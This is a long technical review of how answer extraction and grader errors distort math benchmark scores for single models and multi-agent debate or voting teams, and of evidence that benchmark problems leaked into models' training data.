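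The choice of grader also changes which model scores higher. The larger model leads by 16.5 points under grader A, but the smaller one leads by 6.4 points under grader B and by 1.8 under grader C.

### When only the style changes

The same group then trained Qwen3-8B to reason more briefly, which cut its average response from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The training also led the model to write its answers in plainer notation, such as 1/2 instead of a typeset fraction, and to end more often with the "Answer:" line that the prompt requested.

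| Grader | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.42 |
| B | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.55 |
| C | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.35 |

The same training appears to produce a large gain, a modest gain or a small loss, depending on the grader. Even the loss comes mostly from how the trained model formats its answers. When an answer isn't boxed, Math-Verify's default search finds plain numbers and arithmetic but misses answers such as "Evelyn" or "north". The group added a second pass that puts the text after "Answer:" into a box and grades it again. This raised the trained model's score by 3.2 points and the original's by at most 0.7. With the second pass, the trained model scores 96.2% and the original between 96.4% and 97.1%, so training had hardly changed the model's ability.

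Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, found the same effect in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program accepts. Lyu tested four models with about 7 billion parameters before and after such training on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with answer extractors copied from public code, but only 4.0 points on the same responses with an extractor that reads a stated answer in a box or in the text. About 82% of the apparent gain therefore came from a change in answer format.

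On MATH-500 and GSM8K, extractors that read only boxed answers produced almost no false gain, because the models boxed at least 96% of their readable answers both before and after training. The 82% also depends on the model. Lyu found almost no format gain in a 32-billion-parameter model, the only larger model Lyu could measure.

Changing the prompt to suit the grader can cause its own problems. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, an earlier post by the Qwen3 group, Sang, Xu and colleagues turned off the models' long reasoning and varied the instruction. Qwen3-8B scored 80.5% on MATH-500 when asked to box its answer and 60.4% when asked for an "Answer:" line. Across three benchmarks, 9.5% of the responses to the "Answer:" prompt contained a correct boxed answer that the extractor missed.

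Restoring those answers did not close the gap, and Sang and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar instruction also made the model reason worse. They may be right, but they graded the "Answer:" line by exact text matching and the box by a more lenient comparison. Text matching rejected many correct answers in the later experiment, so some of the apparent loss in reasoning could be another grading error.

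### A leaderboard of 3,751 models

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, had run into these faults on a much larger scale. Its Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models partly on 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems. Each prompt contained five solved examples, each ending with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct". The grader gave no credit for a correct answer in any other form.

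The user SandInTheDunes questioned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's low mathematics score in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. The maintainers replied that they had deliberately penalized the model for not following the format of an example. They argued that people need models that can do this, and that a model that cannot may be useless for some tasks.

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the grader with Math-Verify, its own program for extracting answers and comparing them symbolically, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. On average, a model was credited with solving 61 more problems, which raised its score by 4.66 percentage points. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Because the gains were uneven, the ranking changed, and many models rose by 200 places or more.

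The maintainers' original argument has some merit, since following a format is a useful skill. But that skill needs its own score, because a combined score doesn't show whether a model got the mathematics or the format wrong.

### How often rule-based graders are wrong

The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that a grader rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collects these rates from 58 studies of graders used to train models. Many of these graders are also used to grade benchmarks.

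Rule-based grading programs err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In a study by Cai and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, one such program rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular programs, including Math-Verify, on responses from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers.

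The share of correct answers that the programs accepted fell to 78% on the hardest problem set. It was also lower for stronger models, because the programs had particular trouble grading complex problems that only those models could solve. Such a grader can therefore hide part of a real gain by rejecting a larger share of the better system's correct answers.

Some published error rates look worse than they are because they are calculated as a share of rejected answers rather than of correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based grader had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems, and the grader rejects 10 of those 80 correct answers along with the 20 wrong ones. A third of the grader's 30 rejections are mistakes, but its false-negative rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

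Similar caution applies to Xin's tests. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, then ran four checkers on the rewrites. The checkers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The two lowest rates came from two configurations of Math-Verify, which disagreed with each other on 49.9% of the rewrites. Both configurations rejected 1/2 when a full stop followed it. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the default configuration's failures.

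Error rates on a benchmark are likely to differ from these, because about half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation, and in a real response the full stop usually comes after the box. A checker that compares text had the highest rate, which seems to contradict the Qwen3 results, but Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it was meant to handle. The text checker rejected every rewrite involving sets or unreduced fractions, and those rejections did not count against it. The tests do show that a grader's settings matter, so naming its library is not enough to identify it.

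### Language models as graders

A language model can recognise that "three hours" and "180 minutes" are the same without being given a rule, but it can also accept answers that a program would always reject. Cai and colleagues also tested a model-based grader on MATH-500, and it accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

Other model-based graders have done far better. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), people checked 200 verdicts by Qwen3-32B and found one error, a wrong answer that the model had accepted. Of the 19 verdicts that a simple text check had flagged as suspicious, 18 were correct. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b as a grader on 473 constructed answers to AIME, MATH-500 and science questions. The model made three errors and accepted none of the 36 answers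 that were off by one.

The model's quality explains some of this difference, and the test's difficulty probably explains more. Most of the constructed answers were exact copies of the reference, clearly different answers, or blanks, which are easier to judge than a real model's plausible mistakes. A low error rate on such a test therefore does not guarantee a low error rate on the responses in an experiment.

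All three of gpt-oss-20b's errors were empty answers that it accepted, out of 100 in the test. Smaller graders can be much worse. Huang and colleagues submitted answers with no content, such as a single opening brace, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 29.7% of them. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4%, but larger models are not always reliable. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average.

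Token limits and full context windows produce empty answers even when nobody is cheating, as they did in the long debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran. A system that returns more empty answers gets more undeserved credit. The remedy is to mark empty answers wrong before the model grades anything, as Gupta and colleagues did in their main experiment.

A hybrid grader applies rules first, then uses a model to check only the answers that the rules reject. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. The model cannot reject an answer that the rules have accepted.

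Neither rule-based nor model-based graders can make up for a wrong reference answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates these benchmark errors from grader errors and from real mistakes by the model, and the same distinction applies in mathematics. Xu and colleagues found three problems whose reference answers were wrong while checking rejected responses. A wrong reference answer penalises a system that solves the problem and rewards one that makes the same mistake as the answer key. Even if it lowers two systems' scores equally, it leaves less room to show improvement.

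### From error rates to a false gain

The effect of these errors on a score follows from counting. Suppose a system truly solves a share a of N problems. Of its aN correct answers, the grader accepts a share 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate. Of its (1 − a)N wrong answers, the grader accepts a share FP, the false-positive rate. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

observed accuracy = a(1 − FN) + (1 − a)FP.

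Gupta and Joshi use the same relation for training rewards, in a form that is convenient for comparisons:

observed accuracy = FP + (1 − FN − FP)a.

If two systems have the same error rates, subtracting one score from the other cancels the first term. The observed gap is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − FN − FP, so grading errors cannot produce a gap between equally accurate systems. With the rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 9.0 points under the rule-based grader and 5.0 under the model-based grader.

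A score close to the truth does not prove that the grader is good. With the same rates, a system whose true score is 80% would get 71.7% under the rules and 73.8% under the model. The model comes closer even though it makes more mistakes, because its false positives offset some of its false negatives.

Unequal error rates can create a gain from nothing. Take two systems that both truly solve 80% of the problems, and a grader with no false positives. It rejects 12% of the first system's correct answers but only 2% of the second's, perhaps because the second is a team whose last agent formats answers more carefully. The scores are

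first system: 0.80 × (1 − 0.12) = 70.4%,

second system: 0.80 × (1 − 0.02) = 78.4%.

The second system appears to be eight points better, or 40 problems on MATH-500. When both systems have the same true accuracy a and there are no false positives, the false gain is a(FN₁ − FN₂), so it grows with accuracy. The same two false-negative rates would produce a false gain of 3 points for systems at 30% accuracy and 9.5 points for systems at 95%.

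Error rates can differ far more than in this example. Grader A's false-negative rate fell from about 81% to 12% when Qwen3-8B changed its style, assuming that the model's true accuracy was about 96% both before and after its training and that A accepted no wrong answers.

If the grader is rule-based, researchers can find most of a false gain by reading the answers it rejected. In the example, the grader would reject 148 of the first system's 500 answers, 48 of them correct, and 108 of the second's, 8 of them correct. Counting those 56 answers as correct would bring both systems back to 80%. If the grader is a model, researchers would also have to check a sample of the answers it accepted.

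## The same agent teams under five graders

The experiments in the previous section graded single models. In *MASLab*, Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on agent teams. Their shared codebase gives every multi-agent method the same problems and model settings. They ran the methods on MATH with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and scored the answers with five graders. Three were rule-based programs from earlier multi-agent papers, and two used language models. People also checked answers by hand, which shows how often each grader agreed with them.

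| Grader | Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracts the answer, then compares it with the reference | 98.6% |
| xVerify | a 9-billion-parameter model trained for grading does both in one call | 98.4% |
| DyLAN rules | program | 65.7% |
| "HF" rules | program | 41.7% |
| Hendrycks-style rules | program | 27.3% |

AgentVerse, a method that assembles a new team of agents for each problem, scored 79.0% under the two-step grader and 25.6% under the Hendrycks-style rules. The paper's MATH scores are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with a test of 500 problems. If the test had that many, about 267 fewer of AgentVerse's answers were marked correct under the Hendrycks-style rules.

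The ranking also changed. MAV, in which several verifiers check candidate answers, came first under the two-step grader and tenth under the DyLAN rules. DyLAN, which is also one of the methods, rose from fifth to third under its own rules. A rise of two places is weak evidence, but a grader written for one method is likely to suit that method's output. Huang and colleagues also warn that prompts that require a particular format can raise a team's score under a rule-based grader without improving its reasoning.

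An agreement rate of 27.3% is about what a program would get by rejecting every answer. With Llama, the methods solved between 73% and 82% of the MATH problems, so roughly a quarter of the answers were wrong, and the program would agree with people on those.

### Debate and voting under a better grader

The codebase uses xVerify by default, because it is almost as accurate as the two-step grader and cheaper to run. The table below gives the mathematics results for the two large models. Both date from 2024, and current models are far stronger.

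| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B: single | Vote | Debate | Qwen-2.5-72B: single | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 72.8% | 76.2% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM-Hard | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.6% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 76.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 79.5% | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

On MATH, debate beats voting by 2.2 points (about 11 of 500 problems) with Llama but loses by 0.6 points (about three problems) with Qwen. The comparison does not equalise compute between the two methods. Even a grader that agrees with people 98.4% of the time misjudges about eight answers in 500, so a lead of three problems is well within grading error. The lead of 11 could also shrink noticeably if most of the errors favoured debate.

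### Finding a team's answer

A single model's response usually ends with its answer, but a team's last message may not. In a debate on the chest problem, where the answer is 595, the last agent might approve a colleague's solution without repeating the number, summarise the discussion, or explain why another agent's 560 is wrong. The team has solved the problem in all three cases, but a program that reads only the last message could return nothing or 560.

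Reading the whole transcript causes a different problem. Qiao and colleagues prompt every agent in a debate to box an answer in every round, so two agents produce six boxes in three rounds. After two rounds of the chest debate described earlier, the transcript contains the boxed answers 225, 595, 560 and 595. Which box comes last depends only on the order in which the program lists the agents.

Ferreira and colleagues found that their debating agents routinely repeated other agents' answers before giving their own, so taking the first answer in a reply often meant grading another agent's answer. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers therefore took the last answer stated. This works unless an agent gives its own answer first and criticises the others afterwards. When no agent gave a readable answer, the researchers marked the problem wrong. Dropping it instead would have let a team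 improve its score by failing to answer.

Different roles may also follow different output rules. Yang and colleagues, whose teams worked on olympiad problems, used these:

| Role | Required output |
|---|---|
| Single model | a line with the final answer, then the same answer in a box |
| Planner | changes to the plan, with no final answer |
| Executor | one boxed answer on the last line |
| Reviewer | a diagnosis, then a tag that approves the answer or sends it back |
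| Peer in a discussion | a boxed candidate if the peer wants to propose one |

Their extractor takes the last complete boxed answer or, if there is none, the last line of text. This works for the executor. But if a reviewer's message has no box, the extractor would return the approval tag as the answer, and in a discussion it could return a proposal that the other peers had just rejected.

Yang and colleagues avoid this by having the software track the current candidate answer, so the grader receives the submitted answer rather than the conversation. They also had two other open models regrade all the saved answers, and each pair of the three graders disagreed on 3.4% to 5.8% of them. These rates are well below discussion's 10.4-point lead over the single agent with retries. However, disagreements were more common among the teams' answers to hard problems, which account for much of that lead.

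### Votes lost before grading

Many teams also extract answers while they work, to count votes or decide whether to continue. If the program cannot read an answer, that vote is lost, and no final grader can restore it.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied how false information spreads among three debating agents, using factual, moral and commonsense questions rather than mathematics. The same rule-based program read every response and marked it wrong if it had no clear answer or more than one. The table shows how often GLM-4.7-Flash gave such responses in the study's largest set of debates and in its single-agent runs.

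| Questions | Single agent | Debate decided by vote | Debate decided by the last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 21.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Moral | 7.9% | 28.0% | 4.7% |
| Commonsense | 5.3% | 17.9% | 2.7% |

Extraction hurts the single agent on factual questions and the voting debate on the other two sets. The same model and program can therefore produce a false gain for either side. Part of the single agent's loss may come from its lower output limit (2,048 tokens, against 4,096 in the debates), which would cut off more of its responses.

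The losses also distort comparisons between teams. In this set of debates, taking the last speaker's answer was always at least as accurate as voting, which Becker and colleagues attribute to lost votes. The failure rates vary between models and even between runs. With Llama-3.3-70B they never exceeded 2.1%, and in a separate set of debates with GLM at most 1.5% of final answers were unreadable.

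In mathematics, the choice of extractor can matter just as much. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) counted votes among stored MATH-500 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model without instruction training. Voting scored 54.9% when a mathematical checker parsed each response. When the extractor kept only the last boxed answer, 36.5% of the responses had no usable answer and the score fell to 37.4%.

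The program also needs a rule for unreadable answers. Suppose two of five agents return 595 and the other three return blanks. 595 wins if the program treats blanks as abstentions, but the blank wins by three votes to two if the program counts it as an answer. Gui and colleagues found that this choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points where unreadable answers were rare, but by up to 49 points on an older collection of reasoning tasks where 22.6% of responses were unreadable.

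Huang and colleagues found that 57% of AgentVerse's failures on MATH with the smaller Qwen-2.5-14B were format errors that left it without a final answer. Such errors often occur when the model has to list the team members in a fixed format. They are real failures of the system, but they provide little evidence about whether exchange between agents helps with mathematics.

### Voting on strings and voting on values

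Readable answers can still lose votes if the program does not recognise them as equal. Suppose the correct answer is one half, and five agents answer 1/2, 0.5, `\frac{1}{2}`, 3 and 3.

| How the program compares answers | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 3 gets two; each form of one half gets one | 3 wins |
| Text, after merging the two fractions | 3 gets two; the fraction gets two; 0.5 gets one | tie |
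| Mathematical value | one half gets three; 3 gets two | one half wins |

Three of the five agents correctly answer one half but write it in different forms, and the other two answer 3. A vote that compares answers as strings counts each form separately, so the team submits 3. The final grader then marks the team wrong, even if it accepts every form of one half.

Rules like the one in the middle row are still in use. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a MATH grader that treats `\frac12` and `\frac{1}{2}` as the same answer but `\frac{1}{2}` and 0.5 as different ones, and acknowledges that this may mislabel equivalent answers.

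*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) estimated how much accuracy such rules lose on real answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated five solutions to each of 250 hard MATH problems, in three separate runs. Grouping the answers by mathematical equivalence scored 4.7 points higher than a vote on tidied text. It corrected 39 of the 750 results and made four correct ones wrong. The gain may not come entirely from grouping equivalent answers, because the method fell back on the first solution in 31% of cases. Asking a language model to choose among the five solutions scored 1.9 or 3.2 points below the text vote, depending on the model.

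A gap of 4.7 points is larger than debate's four-point lead over voting in the original GSM8K experiment, although GSM8K answers are plain numbers and much less prone to this fault. On MATH, a team whose last agent writes the answer could beat a string vote without reasoning any better. Debate might gain an advantage even if both sides vote on strings, because debaters see one another's notation and may copy it. Independent samples are generated separately, so a string vote would probably split more of the baseline's correct answers.

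Comparing answers by value can also match answers that are different. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) allows for percentages by treating x, x/100 and 100x as equivalent. This correctly matches 50% with 0.5, but it could also match 3 with 300. The paper uses this matching only to compare candidate answers and grades the final answer separately, but a bad match could still change which answer the system submits.

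Language models can recognise more kinds of equivalence, but their judgements may conflict. A model might judge A equal to B and B equal to C, but A different from C. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) builds training data from majority answers. It checks each pair of answers against the others, drops matches that fit badly, and joins the remaining matches into groups. It accepts an answer only if at least five of eight attempts fall into the same group.

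A model can also count the votes. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) prompts a model to treat 0.75, 3/4, 75% and "three quarters" as the same answer and to return the most common answer. For a fair baseline, that model should receive only the final answers. If it also receives the problem and the solutions, it may judge the reasoning, which would make the baseline a mixture of agents.

### Reformatting the single model's answer too

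If a team's last agent only copies the answer into a clean box, the obvious control is to give the single model the same help. One extra call reads its response and rewrites the final answer in the required format, following the same formatting instructions as the team's last agent. In a voting baseline, every sample needs this treatment before the count. The apparent gain then splits into two parts:

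team − single = (reformatted single − single) + (team − reformatted single).

The first bracketed term is the effect of formatting. In the previous section's example of two equally accurate systems, the false eight-point gain would disappear if reformatting lowered the first system's false-negative rate to the second's.

The extra call must not solve the problem again. If it changes 560 to 595, it has corrected the answer, and the control has become self-refinement. Researchers can detect this by comparing each answer's value before and after the call. If the team's last agent can make corrections, a second control that can also make them would show how much of the team's gain could come from one more look at the solution. The tokens both controls add should count toward the single model's budget.

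In *MASLab*, Huang and colleagues replaced the original debate code's answer extractor, a simple text operation that often failed, with a model call that combines the final answers. They report that this significantly improved debate's performance. The repair was reasonable, since extraction failures don't measure how well debate works, but the single model that scored 72.8% with Llama had no such call. xVerify can read untidy answers, so formatting alone probably explains little of debate's 5.6-point lead over the single model. But the added call can also choose between conflicting answers, and the comparison does not separate that benefit from the benefit of debating.

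Giving every system the same format instructions is useful but cannot replace this control. Bertalanič and Fortuna required the same three-part output in all their conditions and conclude that the format therefore cannot bias their comparisons. That holds only if the agents follow the instruction equally often, and an agent that has just been given several long solutions may follow it less often than one given only the problem.

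Failure rates for each condition can show whether unreadable answers explain a gain in accuracy. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) reports that a program could not read 0.02% of answers when three small models of the same kind debated GSM8K problems, 0.08% when the models differed, and 0.35% when one of them argued for wrong answers. These differences are too small to explain a gain of even one percentage point.

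## Evidence that benchmark problems leaked into training

Grading shows whether an answer is correct, but not whether the model worked it out or remembered it from training. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers usually have to look for signs of leaked problems in a model's output. The best-documented case in mathematics involves MATH-500 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which many multi-agent experiments use.

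### Qwen2.5 and the completion test

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated why other researchers had found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5's scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while the same training did little for Llama. They suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorised the problems.

The check for leaked problems was a completion test, which gave the model only the first part of a problem and let it continue with greedy decoding. The test measured how often the model reproduced the missing text word for word and how often its continuation contained the correct answer.

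One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, including the 2²⁴, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued the same opening with a different question.

The table shows how often two models restored the missing text exactly when they received 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem.

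| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 80% | 60% | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B: 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AMC | 83 | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

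Given the first 60% of the text, the Qwen model restored 273 of the 500 MATH problems and Llama restored 19. The AIME results suggest that this gap is not just due to Qwen being better at mathematics, and so better at guessing how a problem continues. The 2024 and 2025 contests have the same format and similar difficulty, but from the same share of the text Qwen restored six of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems, which appeared after its release.

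The test is less reliable when the models are given 80% of the text. Both models then restored the endings of a few AIME 2025 problems, which they cannot have memorised. They probably managed this because many contest problems end in stock phrases. A completion rate is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless it is compared with the rate on new problems cut at the same point.

When given only 60% of each problem's text, the Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Some of its continuations included coherent worked solutions, so Wu and colleagues suspect that solutions leaked along with the questions.

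*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more models. Given 80% of each problem's text, three Qwen models, including one from the newer Qwen3 family, answered between 58% and 60% of the MATH-500 problems, while a small Llama 3 model answered 2.8%. On AIME 2025, no model answered more than one of the 30 problems.

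That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because small models solve few AIME problems even when given the full text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 2.5% on the complete AIME 2025 problems in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Whether a model can restore a problem's exact wording is a better measure, since it can remember a problem it cannot solve.

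Tu and colleagues also used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a control outside mathematics. Given 80% of each question's text, the Qwen models completed between 12% and 23% of the questions exactly, and Llama completed 20%. The Qwen models therefore have no general advantage over Llama at completing text.

Memorisation is a less certain explanation for the random-reward result. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards gave no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic problems, but these are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, and the researchers scored them with a different reward. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model learning the prompt format.

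### Test items that were not in the prompt

A completion test always shows the model part of the problem, so the model may be able to guess the rest. To avoid this, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, let four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, keep writing after they answered a test question. Each model received several solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, but the researchers turned off the rules that normally end a response. The models wrote up to a fixed limit, and a program compared the extra text with the rest of the test set.

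Under the study's matching rule, an item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, differing at most in capitalization and spacing. A paraphrase does not count, nor does 0.5 in place of 1/2. The study covered 20 benchmarks, two of them in mathematics.

| Base model | GSM8K: question | GSM8K: question and answer | MATH-500: question | MATH-500: question and answer |
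|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 82.0% | 80.1% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 5.4% | 5.1% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 4.7% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% |

ERNIE reproduced more than 1,050 of the 1,319 GSM8K test items. In one output, it answered the first test question, about a woman who sells duck eggs, and then wrote out the second, about the cloth needed for a robe, and the third, about the profit from renovating a house. It also gave worked solutions and the correct answers, 3 and 70,000. A model is unlikely to learn the order of the test set from web pages that quote a few problems, so the training data probably contained a copy of the whole file.

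The zeros for MATH-500 do not rule out that these models saw its problems in training. Qin and colleagues warn that a zero means only that their probe found nothing, and the probe may work poorly on MATH-500. A model that had memorised all 5,000 MATH test problems in their original order would mostly continue with problems outside the selected 500.

Qin and colleagues also recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong, which cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The drop greatly exaggerates how much the score depends on memory, because the published figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the items it had reproduced and between 86% and 87% of the others. Some of the others may have leaked undetected, so the difference of about six points does not measure the benefit of leakage either.

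The study's claim that contamination "has worsened sharply in the past month" has little support. For base models, it compares four recent releases with one another, not with earlier models. It compares older and newer models only for agents on command-line tasks, where Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks and the earlier Kimi K3 did so on one. Extensive leakage is not new, since Qwen2.5, released in 2024, could already restore more than half of MATH-500.

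### How the problems get in

Web pages are one route. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for very large text collections and looked for benchmark questions in them. They divided each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculated

η = pieces found in the collection ÷ all pieces.

A question counted as leaked if η was at least 80%. A web crawl from January 2025 contained 5.5% of the GSM8K questions checked, 0.6% of those from MATH-500 and three of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The next crawl contained 0.8% of the GSM8K questions, 7.8% of those from MATH-500 and one AIME problem, so a model's exposure to leaked questions depends heavily on which crawls its developer used. AIME problems appear on contest websites, and GSM8K problems appear in quizzes and in other benchmarks that reuse them.

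Xu and colleagues found at most 7.8% of MATH-500 in any collection they give results for, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 54.6% of it. Formulas garbled when web pages were converted to text may explain part of the difference, since they would hide some matches. Wu and colleagues point to another likely source, GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions.

Benchmark problems can also leak in during post-training, when developers train models on large collections of contest problems with solutions. One such collection, NuminaMath, has about 860,000 problems. MATH and AIME problems come from the same kinds of contest, so these collections can include test problems unless someone removes them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, states that the developers compared their post-training data with 30 benchmarks and removed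 20,671 samples. These samples made up 0.09% of the data but matched 6% of all the benchmark questions.

Filtering benchmark problems out of training data does not always work. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had filtered out benchmark items. The data for reinforcement learning still contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers reported scores. The developers have since corrected the error.

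The third route is synthetic rewriting, in which a language model rewords existing text or turns it into new exercises. If the source contains a benchmark problem, the rewritten text can contain the same problem in different words, with the diamonds in the chest problem changed to coins, for example. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) searched rewritten web text for runs of ten words that also occur in benchmarks. It flagged at most 0.057% of the documents and called the contamination negligible. But this search can miss reworded problems, because rewording breaks up those runs. The 0.057% also came to 5,991 documents, many times the number of problems in MATH-500.

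Spiesberger and colleagues used two programming benchmarks to test how well standard filters catch reworded or equivalent items. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the items they had found. They also trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Leakage can therefore help with problems that did not leak. However, their definition of an equivalent item includes any training item that supplies the key idea, which in mathematics would cover much ordinary practice.

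### Leaked questions, answers and solutions

A model trained on a web page that contains the chest problem but not its answer still has to work out the total. If the page also gives the answer, 595, the model can recall it. If the page gives the full solution, the model can repeat the steps too, so convincing reasoning in a response does not rule out recall. The model may also reuse the method on similar problems.

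Xu and colleagues found that about 64% of the leaked items in the January 2025 crawl, across all their benchmarks, included the answer. Another 30% contained only the question.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that leaked questions raise scores mainly when solutions leak with them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on other reasoning problems and, in one version, added half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. This raised its average score on the benchmarks from 38.4% to 47.2%. In another version, the same questions appeared only during reinforcement learning, when the model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers. It scored 39.7%, compared with 40.5% when the reinforcement learning used no benchmark questions. The reinforcement learning phase was short, however, and longer exposure might have had more effect.

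### What the detection methods miss

Searching for overlapping text is the most direct method, but it requires access to the training data and misses paraphrases, translations and changes of notation. The search by Xu and colleagues is even case-sensitive.

Completion tests need only the model's output, but a positive result does not show where the model learned the text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of them. Models trained after a stricter filter, which also removed partial matches, completed about 1%.

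The remaining completions came from near-copies, shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, or predictable text such as counting. A near-copy of a benchmark problem is also a leak. False alarms come from predictable text, so the test needs new problems as a control.

Probability-based tests use the fact that a model tends to assign a higher probability to text it trained on. Easy text also gets a high probability, so a single problem reveals little. A method called dataset inference therefore combines weak signals from many problems and compares them with those from similar problems that the model has never seen. Another method, CoDeC, checks whether an example from the same benchmark makes the next problem x easier to predict:

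Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after the example − average log-probability of x alone.

An example usually helps with unfamiliar material, which makes Δ positive. If the model was trained on the benchmark, the example helps little and can even interfere, which makes Δ negative. CoDeC reports strong contamination when Δ is negative for more than 80% of the problems.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested these two methods and a third that generates its own comparison text. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct, with inconclusive verdicts counted as failures. Some of the tests used OLMo 2, whose published training data includes GSM8K's training problems but not its test problems. Dataset inference classified both sets of problems correctly for all three model sizes. However, it also wrongly reported that the models had trained on parts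 of two other benchmarks, perhaps because those parts differed in style or difficulty from the comparison items. CoDeC should have flagged only the GSM8K training problems, but it flagged them for just one of the three sizes and flagged the test problems for two.

The third method failed for lack of data. It needs far more text than a typical benchmark contains to generate a realistic comparison set.

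### How further training hides the signs

Leaks are even harder to detect in reasoning models. Wang and colleagues applied ten detectors to the Qwen model they had trained on leaked solutions. They measured how often a detector ranked a leaked question above one that had not leaked, where guessing gives 50%. A simple detector based on the probability of the model's responses scored 75.5%. Its score fell to 61.3% after the model had a short period of reinforcement learning on clean problems, and to nearly 50% after more training.

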